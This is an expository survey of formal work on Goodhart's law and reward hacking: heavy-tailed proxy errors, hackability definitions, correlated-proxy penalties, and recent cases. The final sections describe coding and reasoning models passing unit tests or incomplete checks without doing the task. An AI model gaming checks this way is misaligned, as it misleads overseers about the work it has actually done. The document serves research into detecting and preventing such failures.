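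In Aouad and colleagues' selection model, an arbitrary admissible response is as good on average as one from the starting policy, so optimizing a useless proxy neither helps nor hurts. Such optimization does harm in Marklund and colleagues' model, where an arbitrary outcome is instead much worse than the starting point. The second assumption seems closer to reinforcement learning on a language model, which begins with readable text and can drift into strings that no person would write.

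The main weakness of the first theorem is its assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is bad gives the agent no information about similar ones, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize from the comparisons they were trained on. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward. The agent can then generalize perfectly within a group but not between groups, and the amount of information required may still be very large.

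Marklund and colleagues cite Krakovna's list among the evidence that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, and argue that this may not remain true as agents become more capable. But their theorems do not give the location of the peak or the rate at which the reward falls after it, so a developer could not use them to choose a KL penalty.

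## When does optimizing a noisy proxy gain nothing?

If very large errors are common enough, a proxy's errors can cancel every gain from optimization, even when they are unrelated to how good a response is. Alignment researchers Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa set out the conditions in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post from May 2023. Over the next year and a half, they developed it into a NeurIPS paper, changing their model of optimization, dropping an assumption from the main result and testing real reward models.

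### Independent errors with heavy tails

The proxy score is U = V + Z, where V is the true objective and Z is the proxy's error. In their 2023 post, Thomas and Kwa assume that V and Z are independent. They model optimization as keeping only the responses whose proxy score is at least t, then raising t. They say they are studying regressional Goodhart, which Garrabrant had called by far the most benign kind.

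A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that a draw Z exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) · P(Z > x) grows without limit for every positive s. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The bell curve is light-tailed, as is any distribution with an upper bound. Power laws are heavy-tailed, such as the distribution of an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t of at least 1.

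If an error is larger than 4, the chance that it is also larger than 5 is below 1% under a standard bell curve and 64% under the power law.

Suppose V and Z both follow the standard bell curve and add up to a proxy score of 10. A split of 5 and 5 is about nine million times as likely as V = 1 and Z = 9, so a high score nearly always includes some real quality. If both follow the power law, V = 1 and Z = 9 is about 21 times as likely as an even split, and high scores come almost entirely from one of the two. If one has a heavier tail, it dominates as t rises.

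Thomas and Kwa prove two results about this, with the details in an appendix post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023):

- If Z has a heavy tail and V's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t, the average V among the selected responses returns to its starting value as t grows. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailedness, which the usual examples meet.)
- If Z's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper bound, the average V grows without limit.

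They call the first outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. A forum reader objected that ending up where one started is not a catastrophe, and worried that an AI company might find the result reassuring. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for when a model completely loses an old skill while learning a new one.

The first result shows that Garrabrant's advice to choose the highest proxy value anyway can fail even when noise is the only problem. The second extends the regressional identity beyond normally distributed and bounded noise.

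In an invented example, the expected true value V of the response chosen by best-of-n first rises with n, then falls back to average. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores 999 responses in 1,000 correctly. The remaining response's score includes an error of at least 1,000, drawn from a power law and independent of V. If none of the n responses has such an error, best-of-n picks the best one. Otherwise, it picks the one with the largest error, whose quality is average in expectation.

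| Responses drawn (n) | Chance of no large error | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.0 |

Independent noise with a heavy tail produces the same rise and fall as extremal Goodhart, so Garrabrant's test cannot distinguish the two unless someone has first checked the tails.

Thomas and Kwa considered a practical case in which people ask an AI system for alignment research and keep only the plans that human judges rate very highly. If the judges' errors have much heavier tails than the quality of the plans, strong enough selection gives plans no better than random ones. Since nobody knows how the quality of such plans is distributed, Thomas and Kwa recommend looking for an evaluator whose errors have light tails.

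### Why independent errors cannot do worse than nothing

The 2023 post asks readers to show that, under independence, the selected responses are never worse on average than random ones. The appendix proves this by first fixing the error at some value z. A response then passes the threshold t if V is at least t − z, and responses with V above a cutoff are on average at least as good as all responses. Since this holds for every z, it holds for the average over z.

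Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, because a response is selected only if it outscores the others. The extension below, which is not in the posts or the paper, needs only one more idea.

1. Draw n responses. Pick one of them, and fix its error as well as the proxy scores of all the others.
2. This response wins if its V exceeds a certain number, namely the highest rival score minus its own error.
3. Its V is independent of that number. So when it wins, its V is on average at least as high as the starting average.
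4. The same is true for each of the n responses, whatever the fixed values were. The average V of the winner is therefore at least the starting average.

The argument also applies to any procedure that multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with its proxy score. The optimal policy under a KL penalty, when one exists, results from this kind of reweighting.

So heavy-tailed independent noise could explain a fall from a peak, but a fall below the starting level under best-of-n requires errors that depend on quality. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n with their weakest reward model ended below the starting policy's accuracy. Unless that drop was due to chance, the reward model's errors depended on whether an answer was right.

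The test is less conclusive for reinforcement learning, because a policy can drift during training in ways unrelated to the proxy score, and that drift could also lower quality. The negative gold rewards that Wolf and colleagues measured are therefore weaker evidence about the errors.

### Large rewards for almost no KL divergence

Selecting on a threshold is a crude model of RLHF with a KL penalty. Kwa studied RL with that penalty directly in May 2024, in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, and dropped the independence assumption, the most criticized part of the earlier work. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

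Take the power law again, under which an error exceeds t with probability 1/t². An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million responses. A new policy makes such responses more common, so that they occur once in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before. Errors above 10,000 average 20,000 under this law, so the average proxy score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

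Going further out in the tail gives more reward for less.

| Errors above | Original chance | New chance | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 50,000 | 40 | 0.0003 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in a million | 200 | 0.00002 |

The general proof works by raising the chance of exceeding t to c/t, for some constant c, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the negative logarithm of the original chance. Under a heavy tail, this negative logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Under an exponential tail, where the original chance is e^(−t), the negative logarithm is exactly t and the divergence stays near c.

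A language model can carry out this plan in principle. It writes one word fragment at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so every probability distribution over finished texts has a policy that produces it.

If V has light tails, a policy this close to its starting point can hardly change V. By the square-root limit, 0.0105 nats can shift a normally distributed V by at most 0.15 standard deviations in either direction, while the proxy score has risen by 20. This limit holds however V and Z are related. If V has heavy tails as well, the KL divergence restricts neither V nor Z, and V could even fall without limit.

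For light tails the conclusion reverses, but this result assumes that V and Z are independent. The best policy under a penalty of strength b multiplies each response's probability by e^(U/b), which equals e^(V/b) · e^(Z/b). Because of independence, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy therefore gets exactly as much V as if it had optimized V directly under the same penalty, although the noise adds KL divergence without increasing V. If V is normally distributed with variance σ², the gain is σ²/b, which grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

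The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalized run would more likely raise both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case V might rise too. They worry more about setups that hold the KL divergence at a target value. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Once the average reward is already large, exploiting bigger errors increases reward far more than improving quality does, so when KL divergence is limited, the policy gets the most reward by giving up quality.

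The post had also warned that such a policy might be impossible to distinguish from the starting policy, since it behaves normally almost all the time. A reader pointed out that rewards large enough to shape training would stand out in the training data. Kwa agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult". He was still concerned about future training methods in which people can't inspect the rewards.

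### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* first appeared at an ICML workshop in 2024, and the final version appeared at NeurIPS that December. The NeurIPS paper examines two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Measuring a reward model's error directly requires the true objective, so the paper tests the models' scores instead. Light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

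| Reward model | Texts scored | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 30,000 strings of random word fragments | Close to a bell curve |
| Starling | 30,000 strings of random word fragments | Ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a bell curve |
| Starling | 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat | Close to a bell curve |

Kwa and colleagues give the last row more weight than the second because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than random text.

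Sampling cannot reach far into a tail. With 30,000 samples, the rarest responses one sees are about 1 in 30,000, but the damage in the power-law example came from responses at 1 in 100 million or beyond. So Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring texts, using a method developed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best text it found scored 2.24 on Starling, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that gave this text 1% of the time would use more than 13 nats of KL divergence to gain about 0.02 in reward, whereas a heavy tail would allow a large gain for little divergence. A stronger search might still find something worse.

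After reviewers asked for more evidence, the team added two experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed errors. One simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. The errors were independent of V and, in most cases, varied half as much. With normally distributed errors, V rose throughout. With errors from log-normal or Student's t-distributions, V peaked and then declined in all six combinations, and in five of them the peak came at around 100 to 1,000 draws (3.6 to 5.9 nats). With the most extreme distribution, the Lévy, V never rose much above zero. So heavy-tailed noise can produce a peak well within the range that Gao and colleagues measured.

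In the other experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. A reward model stood in for the true objective, and the proxy was that model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through, the Pythia model wrote reasonable text that used "the" too often. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim that such a collapse is inevitable.

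Clipping also has drawbacks where extreme outcomes matter. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A reader of the 2023 post suggested averaging many independent evaluations, but this makes the tail smaller without making it less heavy. If five independent errors each exceed t with probability 1/t², their average exceeds t with probability about 1/(5t²), because a single huge error can push it above t. The lowest of the five exceeds t with probability only 1/t¹⁰. This favours the conservative ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested, although the errors in those ensembles were far from independent.

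### When errors depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the true objective should not fall, but Gao and colleagues measured a fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality, because optimizing for high errors may also produce features that people dislike. They leave open two other explanations: open reward models have heavy tails that the search missed, or OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

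Readers had raised the point about dependence from the start. One asked in what realistic situation an error would be independent of the true objective. Thomas and Kwa's side of the discussion replied that some features of a plan earn high ratings because they make it better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, earn them without improving the plan. If the two kinds of features vary separately, V and Z are independent. Another reader thought catastrophic Goodhart was much more likely to come from dependence than from heavy tails, because people choose a proxy that works in ordinary situations, and elsewhere it may have nothing to do with the goal. For example, a smiling face usually belongs to a happy person, but it would not in a world full of smiling dummies.

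The reply conceded that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but they had not set out to model it. They were more interested in the fact that optimization can fail even when error and quality are independent. In the 2024 discussion, Kwa called the independence assumption "required and pretty unrealistic", and expected the outcome to depend mainly on how good the responses with extreme errors are.

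Thomas had guessed that it would be enough for the error to have a light tail at every level of V, perhaps with some mild conditions on V. A counterexample from the same forum thread, which the NeurIPS paper repeats, shows that the conditions can't be very mild. In it, V follows a standard normal distribution. For some responses the proxy makes a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4, and it scores all the others correctly. The table shows the average V as selection on the proxy gets stronger.

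| Responses with errors | Average V in the limit |
|---|---|
| All | Rises without limit |
| Those with V between −1 and 1 | 1 |
| Those with V below 0 | 0 |
| Those with V below −1 | −1 |

The second row is the published counterexample. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1. Among the responses with errors, those near V = 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score, so under a bell curve they make up nearly all of the responses with errors at very high scores. The last two rows are variations on this counterexample and show that the conclusion still holds after the correction. In every row the errors are unbiased and light-tailed at each level of V. Removing the errors from the best responses makes the proxy more accurate but turns unlimited gains into a loss, because the highest scores then go to the responses that the proxy can overrate.

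*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a general method for constructing an unbiased proxy for which optimization does worse than random choice. The method works for any V with a finite average and no lower bound.

### Tails and dependence together

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang studied the same question in 2024, also for independent errors and without assuming a particular training method. Majka and El-Mhamdi combined these results with those of Kwa and colleagues. When the goal has light tails, a heavy-tailed error limits how far the goal can rise, and the problem gets worse as the error's tail gets heavier. When both have heavy tails, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

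Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop independence in two cases. They define two more forms of the law besides the benign one: a *weak* form, in which the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and a *strong* form, in which it falls to its minimum. Catastrophic Goodhart is an example of the weak form, because the average goal only returns to its starting value.

Their first case is the joint bell curve. Let a be the variance of the goal, v the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among responses with a proxy score above a high threshold m, the average goal is roughly

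m · (a + c) / (a + v + 2c).

With a goal variance of a = 4 and an error variance of v = 1, the goal averages 80% of the proxy score if goal and error are independent, about 71% if their covariance c is 1, and 100% if c is −1. When the error shrinks as quality rises, it takes more quality to reach a high score. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the multiplier positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, v = 4 and c = −1.5, the average goal falls by a quarter of a point for each point of proxy score. But proxy and goal are then negatively correlated, so the goal declines from the start. Joint bell curves therefore cannot reproduce the peak in the 2022 curves, whatever the covariance.

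In the second case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error follows a power law, with large errors occurring where the goal is low. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the goal averages about (η/m)^(k−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger k means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and k = 3, this average is about 0.01 at m = 10 and 0.0001 at m = 100. As m grows, the average approaches zero, the goal's minimum, which could not happen if the errors were independent of the goal.

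A lighter tail lowers the average goal here, to about 0.001 at m = 10 with k = 4, instead of 0.01. Under independence, the ranking is reversed. This example shows that measuring a reward model's tail is not enough to predict what optimization will do to the true objective, and that one also needs to know how good the model's most overrated responses are. It doesn't show that light tails are dangerous in themselves, because in this construction k also controls how strongly a large error implies a low goal. In June 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed a survey of tails in real applications as future work.

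## How has reward hacking been defined formally?

Four papers published at machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 give formal accounts of how optimizing a proxy goes wrong. They examine whether optimizing a proxy that omits part of the true objective must eventually do harm, whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimize, why the true reward starts to fall as optimization continues, and what makes a proxy reasonable. All four cite the Goodhart taxonomy, but none sets out to formalize any of its categories.

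### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; NeurIPS 2020) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot receives a proxy that depends only on the described attributes, and it keeps raising that proxy as far as it can.

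Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. In the table, the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

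| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This need not be a disaster, because the lowest value may be tolerable.

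Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall very low. The result then holds for every choice of included attributes and every method of optimization. Diminishing returns are the typical cause. Suppose two attributes x and y can add up to at most zero, and utility is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y). A robot that raises only x, starting from x = −2 and y = 2, first improves utility from −4.25 to −2, at x = 0. By x = 10, utility has fallen to about −1,024. They also present the recommender example as a case of the theorem, but there the damage stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it.

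They also propose two remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that matter most in the current state. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If the robot might waste resources, the best guarantee is a gain of zero, achieved by switching it off at once. Updating the proxy also requires the person to compare the importance of all the attributes, even those that no proxy ever includes.

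### Any disagreement counts

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward, even if training would never make that change. They chose this strict test because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

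Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as each policy the robot could follow always cleans the same set of rooms. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy score then adds at least one rewarded room and loses at most the kitchen, so the total value to the owner cannot fall.

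That safety disappears once the robot can act at random.

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen every day, attic on nine days in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Attic every day, nothing else | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Moving from the upper policy to the lower one raises the proxy by 0.1 and costs the owner 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the reward for each action in each state, so it is linear in them. If the agent may use any random policy, it can shift the frequencies slightly in every direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same directions, some small shift raises one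 and lowers the other.

Hacking is impossible for a pair of rewards only if one is *trivial*, giving every policy the same value, or the two are *equivalent*, ranking all policies in the same order. Different rewards can be equivalent. For example, multiplying a reward by ten preserves the order, as does the potential-based shaping that Krakovna and colleagues discussed.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help because both sets still leave room for small shifts. For a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that a safe proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Along a line,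 a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any two nontrivial rewards rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward as a problem, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to produce such behaviour. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. The definition also does not distinguish a tiny loss of true reward from an enormous one. They suggest ignoring losses below some threshold, or measuring how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order.

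They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They say developers should train a policy on such rewards in a controlled setting, then validate it before deploying it. But they also write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and their theorem does not distinguish dangerous proxies from harmless ones.

### Why the true reward turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai, Skalse and colleagues use the same visit frequencies to explain why optimizing a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The frequencies an agent can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Each reward points in a direction through this shape, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree.

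An agent that follows the steepest path up the proxy first moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the agent reaches a wall and turns to move along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

An invented two-dimensional example shows the turn. Let x and y be changes in how often the agent does two things. The proxy is x and the true reward is x − y, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. The constraints are x ≤ 2 + y/3 and y ≤ 3.

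| Position | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First wall | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Corner | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

As the agent moves along the wall, it raises y by three units for each unit it adds to x. It gains a little proxy reward and loses all the true reward it had earned.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. That length is 1 in this example, so the threshold is sin θ. The gain is 1 on the way to the wall and about 0.32 along it. With θ = 45°, the threshold is 0.71, so the agent stops at the wall and keeps a true reward of 2. With θ = 10°, the threshold is 0.17, so the agent continues along the wall, and any true reward within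 10° of the proxy would keep rising.

They tested the account in small artificial environments, including grids, a cliff with a risk of slipping, and randomly generated worlds. For each true reward, they made ten proxies by blending it with a second random reward. Over 30,400 measurements, the true reward ended below its peak 19.3% of the time. This percentage depends on how they blended the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks. But nearly all of these pairs would count as hackable under the 2022 definition, even though most of them didn't leave the true reward below its peak.

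The stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if most would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

To apply the rule, the designer must estimate the visit frequencies, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. The designer also needs a trustworthy θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the way the proxy was learned, or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the chosen θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

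### Proxies that work until someone optimizes them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the hackability criterion rules out almost every useful proxy. They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from absurd ones, such as the negative of the true reward, which does harm when optimized but which nobody would call a proxy. They also want a threshold, so that a mediocre result doesn't automatically count as hacking.

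Their solution starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In Pan and colleagues' merging example, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving. That correlation breaks down when drivers stop on the ramp, which ordinary drivers almost never do.

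Because this definition sets the threshold at the base policy, a policy can be overoptimized without having hacked the reward. On the invented reinforcement learning curve used earlier, a policy at 100 nats is well past the peak but still does better than the base policy, so it hasn't hacked the reward by this definition.

The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure all gains over the base policy in that policy's standard deviations. Then

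true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies have moved from the base policy's. For each situation, it takes how many times more often the new policy gets there, minus one, and averages this over the new policy's situations. The proof is short:

1. Split the standardized proxy into r times the standardized true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward.
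2. Moving to a new policy can change the average of any such quantity by at most √χ². This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. The remainder therefore contributes at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must be r times the true gain.

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 2 at χ² = 16 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy during training. In theory, that multiple is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs a weaker penalty.

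This penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty in RLHF when a policy favours behaviour that was very rare under the base policy. In the earlier power-law example, a policy made huge errors 100,000 times more common with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats, but its χ² divergence would be about 100. The guarantee doesn't cover that example, because a correlation requires finite variances. Unlike the KL penalty, the new penalty also compares the situations a policy reaches, not only the actions it chooses. An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step stays close to it in its actions, yet the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

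The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength tried. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit frequencies | Trained on true reward |
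|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Comparing visit frequencies clearly helped in the glucose and gridworld environments. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. In RLHF the difference is 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, and the best pandemic result came from a KL penalty on the states visited. The RLHF row has no last entry because the larger reward model used in place of the true reward could itself be hacked with enough optimization.

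Calculating r and picking the best penalty strength both require the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues note that their theorem can certify an improvement when a policy makes the right-hand side positive, but it doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

In the glucose experiment, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true objective and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. This choice doesn't affect whether the two rewards are hackable under the 2022 definition, which is symmetric, but it determines which policy counts as the hack under the 2024 definition.

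### Newer definitions and the size of the loss

Later papers have mostly adapted these definitions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the correlated-proxy version, calls it less strict than hackability, and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in that sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against all rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, instead of a single proxy.

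*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the 2022 definition from rewards to world models, the learned simulations in which some agents plan. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second does better in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. A finite list of policies guarantees a safe alternative for rewards but not for world models. A relaxed version of the definition allows small errors and gives a planning horizon within which the agent stays safe.

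All of these definitions depend on the true reward, so a developer who can observe only the proxy cannot check them directly. Most also reveal little about the size of the loss. Hackability depends only on how policies are ranked, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss grows without limit but do not show how soon. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes the work of Skalse, Karwowski and their colleagues as explaining mechanisms, and aims to quantify performance instead.

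*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses the size of the loss directly, using two reference values. *Baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that is very simple to describe and unrelated to what people want, such as the world jumping between arbitrary states. Orthogonal value is usually far lower than baseline value, because people have spent a long time improving the world to suit themselves.

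A robot that knocks over a vase performs slightly below the baseline, which is harmful but not catastrophic. Performance is more catastrophic the closer it comes to orthogonal value. If the baseline is 100 and orthogonal value is 0, an agent that leaves people at 20 has lost 80% of the difference between them. Marklund and colleagues prefer this scale to one that ends at the worst possible outcome because the usual worry is an agent that does harm as a by-product, not one that intends it. Using the scale still requires someone to estimate both reference values.

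### What the four papers took from the taxonomy

All four groups cite Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give it one sentence, which mentions its four mechanisms. Their own model draws on the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that can't cover every eventuality. Majka and El-Mhamdi also trace that model to incomplete contracts, and write that Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy separated cases without fully formalizing the problem.

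Skalse and colleagues also mention the four mechanisms once, and they cite Krakovna's list for examples. They draw most clearly on forum writing when they discuss whether a reward should describe a narrow task or broad human values, a question their theorem bears on directly. There they cite a 2019 Alignment Forum post by Paul Christiano. Karwowski and colleagues quote Goodhart's original wording and Strathern's, and credit Manheim and Garrabrant with elaborating on the law, but they don't use the four mechanisms either.

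Yet Garrabrant's 2017 example of points inside a circle closely resembles the geometric account. In both, proxy and goal rise together until the agent approaches the edge of what is possible, where increasing the proxy further reduces the goal. The recommender example limits the sum of squares, which is the same circle in four dimensions. None of the papers mentions Garrabrant's example, and anyone who draws a limited set of options and two directions will soon find this picture, so the resemblance is evidence that they share a problem but not that the papers borrowed his idea.

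Laidlaw and colleagues come closest to formalizing a category from Garrabrant's taxonomy, extremal Goodhart. Their definition involves a correlation that holds in ordinary cases and fails in cases that ordinary behaviour never reaches, which matches that category almost exactly. Their remedy of staying near familiar behaviour also matches Garrabrant's advice. However, they cite the taxonomy only in a list of works that treat reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law. They justify the definition by how designers choose proxies, and they take the remedy, regularization, from RLHF practice.

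These researchers worked close to the alignment field. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Skalse was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by 2023, and Laidlaw had an AI fellowship from the funder Open Philanthropy. They could easily have met the taxonomy's categories in conversation, but the papers record no such influence. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) again draws on economics, starting from a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that agents with several tasks shift their effort toward the ones their employer can measure. Its review of AI safety research credits Skalse and colleagues with defining reward hacking and does not mention the taxonomy.

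## What do the catalogues of 2024 to 2026 record?

Krakovna's spreadsheet gained almost no entries after 2020, but by early 2025 researchers had many new cases to collect. Most came from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and from coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files. Developers train and test both on tasks that a program can grade, and some models had begun to earn credit without doing the task.

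### Rewards from automatic checks

Some tasks don't need a learned reward model, because a program can check the result. In mathematics, the program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. For code, developers write unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Training with these checks as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

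Unit tests are still a proxy. *TritonRL* (2025), which trains models to write fast programs for graphics chips, notes that tests often miss unusual inputs or some of the task's requirements. Some models have passed by calling ready-made library routines instead of writing the requested program.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a small task to show how training goes wrong when a check is incomplete. A model must produce a string of twelve digits, each 1 or 2, but only the last two are checked. A random string passes one time in 4 but is fully correct only one time in 4,096. The training algorithm compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, so a group with identical rewards has no effect on the model. Once every response has the right last two digits, the rewards are all the same and no longer move the model toward a fully correct string.

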